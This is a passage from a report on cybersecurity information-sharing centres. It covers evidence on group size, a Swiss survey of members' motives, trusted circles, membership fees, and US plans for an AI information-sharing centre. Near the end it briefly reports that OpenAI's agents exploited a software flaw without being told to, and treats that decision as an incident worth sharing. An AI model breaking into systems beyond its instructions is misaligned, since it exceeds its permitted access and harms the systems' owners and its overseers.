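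This is the most direct evidence on size from any of these centres, and it favours large ones, but it is weak evidence of cause. Membership grew at a nearly constant rate from September 2015, so the effect of having more members is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved over those years, such as the software. Recent events also had less time to finish. An event posted in January 2022 counted as complete only if it finished in the few weeks before the data ended, and this cutoff alone would make completion times appear to fall as membership grew. The researchers also had to leave out the number of other events open at the same time, which had a stronger correlation with completion time (0.74) than any variable they kept. They say they could not establish causality.

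### Why members share: the Swiss survey

The Luxembourg records show what members did but not why. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) examined the reasons for sharing in *To share or not to share*, a survey of the closed user group of Switzerland's national sharing centre. The group's 424 members were senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at banks, energy companies, government bodies and other operators of critical infrastructure. The government had checked their backgrounds before admitting them, and no law obliged them to share anything.

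A member who learns of a threat can post it on an internal message board, where others may comment. Those who want to know more arrange to meet over lunch or at a small conference and share the details in person. The most sensitive exchanges therefore take place between a few people, although the centre has hundreds of members.

In late 2017, 262 members answered an anonymous questionnaire, a response rate of 62 per cent. To measure the frequency of sharing, it asked them how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they often shared their own experience, knowledge and documents. To measure intensity, it asked how often they commented when somebody else had shared something, in seven steps from "never" to "every time". Their answers suggest that they valued sharing more than they practised it. On average, they scored 4.1 out of 5 for believing that sharing reduces risk, but only 2.7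 for frequency, and they commented between "rarely" and "occasionally".

The researchers then tested which beliefs went with more sharing among the 188 members who had answered all the relevant questions. The table gives the change in sharing frequency, on its five-point scale, for each one-point rise in a belief.

| What the member believed | Frequency of sharing | Commenting on others' reports |
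|---|---|---|
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Others will help in return | +0.22 | More |
| Sharing will bring better pay or job security | +0.24 | No clear link |
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | −0.23 | Less |
| Sharing improves one's reputation among members | No clear link | No clear link |
| Other members' knowledge is reliable and useful | +0.30 | No clear link |

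Only two beliefs were linked to both kinds of sharing: that others would help in return, and that sharing takes a lot of time and effort. The second was the belief most strongly linked to commenting. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, described this obstacle as institutional barriers, such as cumbersome rules for labelling and storing what members share. The published questions cover only time and effort, so they do not show whether the centre's rules were to blame or members were simply short of time.

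The study measured trust by asking whether colleagues' knowledge was reliable, effective and useful. The researchers had also asked whether colleagues would take advantage of what a member shared, but dropped that question because its answers did not fit well with the rest. The finding on trust therefore shows that people share more often when they think well of other members' expertise, but not whether they share more when they trust others to keep a secret, which matters more for candour.

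Trust and expected rewards seemed to partly substitute for each other. The link between sharing and hopes of better pay or job security was weaker among members who thought more highly of their colleagues' knowledge. Length of membership made no clear difference, which is slightly surprising if trust takes years to build.

All these results are associations measured at one time and based on self-reports. Managers may believe in sharing because they have already found it useful. People who did not answer the questionnaire may also be less likely to use the message board. Because the survey covered one centre, the number of members did not vary, so the survey cannot show the effect of growth. The results do suggest that growth could harm sharing by making it more laborious or by weakening the expectation that others will return a favour.

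Mermoud and colleagues advise governments against making sharing compulsory, arguing that people who are required to share may send irrelevant, late or false information. They did not test this, since nobody in their sample had to share.

### The case for several small groups

In *When More, Smaller Ones Are Better Than Fewer, Larger Ones*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Spijkervet argues that organisations should join several small collaborations instead of one large one. Spijkervet bases the argument on theories of trust and awareness, without new measurements.

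The main advantage of size is that inviting more organisations improves the chance that one of them will understand a new attack, since nobody knows in advance which one will. But the others still have to find that organisation and persuade it to speak. Spijkervet thinks people can judge whether to trust someone when they understand that person's situation and temptations, which is harder across industries. Large, mixed groups therefore depend on contracts. A contract can be drawn up quickly, but it works badly for events that nobody foresaw when writing it, and members may have to renegotiate it each time they change what they share.

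Members of a mixed group may also disagree about which problem to solve. In the American financial sector, according to interviews that Spijkervet cites, some organisations wanted to catch the attackers while others wanted to prevent the next attack. Discussions in such groups tend to drift towards general strategy, which everyone can talk about, but few members learn anything they can act on. The chemical sector shared cyber information through personal relationships in a small community. Smaller companies often lacked those relationships and missed the information.

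The two sectors differ in many ways besides the size of their groups, so comparing them illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The size of the financial centre is also uncertain. Spijkervet gives it 4,400 members in about 2013, while Liu and colleagues give it 7,000 in 2010. The two figures probably count different things, since a centre can count companies, subscribers or individual users.

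Much of the argument is also about how different the members are. A large group of similar banks might avoid most of these problems, all of which might arise in a small group made up of a bank, a hospital and a chemical company. For AI, the proposed SAFE exchange's varied membership would count against it more than its size. Spijkervet asks other researchers to check whether small collaborations are more productive, but neither the Swiss nor the Luxembourg study checks this.

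### Trusted circles inside a large centre

A large centre can let members share within small groups without splitting into separate centres. The Swiss centre lets a member choose, for each item, whether to share it with the centre's staff only, with selected peers from the same industry, or with everyone. Mermoud and colleagues say this eases members' fear of leaks. The IT industry's centre in the United States has special interest groups, including forums for AI-related threats.

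The table shows how much a circle reduces the risk of a leak, using the earlier invented example in which each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report. It assumes a centre of 424 people and a circle of eight members, and counts the centre's staff as a single recipient.

| Audience | Recipients | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1 | 1% |
| A circle of eight | 7 | 6.8% |
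| All members | 423 | 98.6% |

Given that risk, nobody would send an embarrassing report to all 424 members, but a member might well send it to seven people in similar jobs. Those seven would also understand it more easily, and the sender would have only seven suspects if it leaked. Because members choose the audience for each report, they can be more open about some events than others.

The drawback of small circles is that other members may never hear the warning. Suppose the 424 members are divided into 53 circles of eight, and a new attack hits two members at random. The chance that both belong to the same circle is 7/423, or 1.7 per cent. Otherwise, two circles each see an isolated event, and nobody recognises a pattern unless the centre's staff see both reports or a member passes one on. Spijkervet's solution is overlapping membership, so that somebody who belongs to two groups can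 carry a warning between them. Passing it on takes time and requires its author's permission, and the shared member must first notice that it matters to the other group.

A simpler remedy is for members to send a full account to their circle and a short technical warning to everyone. Staff can then compare the warnings and, when several look alike, ask the members who sent them for more detail. Writing two versions takes extra effort, however, and effort was the obstacle most strongly linked to not sharing in the Swiss survey. The centre's staff could avoid adding to members' work by preparing the short version themselves.

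Circles also create insiders and outsiders. A newcomer or small company may receive only the general warnings, as in the chemical sector, and so has little reason to share its own best information. Circles make a centre's performance harder to judge too, because private exchanges do not appear in its common records.

### What a fee does to participation

Charging a fee does not necessarily prevent free riding, because a member can pay and still not share information. Liu and colleagues modelled this with two companies that belong to the US financial centre. Each has a fixed security budget to divide between technology and membership. Information from the centre makes the technology more effective, but telling the centre about a breach reduces customers' confidence in the company.

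| How the centre charges | What the companies do in the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The company with more to gain, relative to its costs, does all the sharing, or nobody shares |
| According to a company's total assets | One may still free ride, and it can be the one with more to gain |
| According to how much information it requests | Nobody shares |

The third result also assumes that the full price rises in line with the total amount of information the centre holds. A company's budget then buys the same amount of information however much the members have contributed, so the company bears the cost of sharing and gains nothing from it. In all three arrangements, what a company pays does not depend on what it contributes. Liu and colleagues propose tying membership to an insurance plan that would reward sharing and pay members who suffer a loss.

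These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the model uses no records of what the centre's members shared. The researchers point out that Heartland Payment Systems, which announced a huge theft of card data in January 2009, was a member, and that hackers had attacked the retailer TJX in a very similar way two years earlier. But one breach cannot show whether the centre lacked the warning or Heartland failed to use it. Judging by Luxembourg, where 485 organisations contributed, the model is also too pessimistic about sharing. However, the heavy dependence on a few of those organisations resembles a milder version of the model's first result.

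MS-ISAC, the sharing centre for American state and local governments, moved to paid membership when more than two decades of federal funding ended in September 2025. By 11 February 2026, eleven states had committed to statewide paid memberships, according to the Center for Internet Security's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026).

Eleven is 22 per cent of the 50 states, but fewer than 78 per cent of members may have left, because cities, counties and agencies in the other states may pay for themselves. No total membership figure since the change appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many members left. The change has clearly shifted who decides whether a town takes part. A statewide membership presumably lets a small town join without paying, while a similar town in a state without one has to pay or go without. Towns with few security staff probably need the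 warnings most and can least afford them.

A centre that loses members would also miss many rare attacks, though it would still hear about common ones. Suppose it keeps a random 22 per cent of its potential members, and every member notices and reports an attack on itself. The chance that the centre hears nothing is less than 1 per cent (0.78^20) if criminals attack 20 towns, but 61 per cent (0.78^2) if they attack only two. AI incidents of a new kind are likely to be rare at first, so a fee that drives members away would do more harm to an exchange for them.

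MS-ISAC is still operating. On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, announced a pilot with OpenAI to explore how AI could help state and local governments defend themselves. The announcement does not mention OpenAI reporting its own incidents to the centre.

### The planned centre for AI threats

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information on threats such as AI-written phishing messages, autonomous malware and weaknesses in models. They would probably also use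 it to brief the government, which could then warn everybody else.

In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked dedicated systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the AI information-sharing centre was moving between government departments and that there were several options to consider. There was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Andersen said the priority was to balance government and industry leadership, and that officials did not want to duplicate something companies already had.

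IT-ISAC, the IT industry's sharing centre, sees no need for a separate centre for AI threats. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats and exchange information through a national council, and the government could send them its intelligence today. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but the argument is sound for criminals who use AI. It is less convincing for an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to, because there is no attacker to study and the most useful evidence belongs to the developer.

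The sector model also causes difficulty because the US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add it, with CISA in charge. Designation would give AI companies government services such as threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected agencies to fight over which would lead. By November CISA's position looked weak, because *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was conspicuously missing from the administration's new task force.

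Meanwhile the government has built a narrower system. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on software vulnerabilities that AI had found. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, checks these reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the affected companies and agencies. Gold Eagle would be well suited to handling a report of the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents exploited in July, but not a report of the agents' decision to exploit it, from which other developers had more to learn.

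The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. A lapse would affect the existing centres as well as any new one.

By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC or said who could join, what members would pay or who would see their reports. In February, Andersen had wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE.
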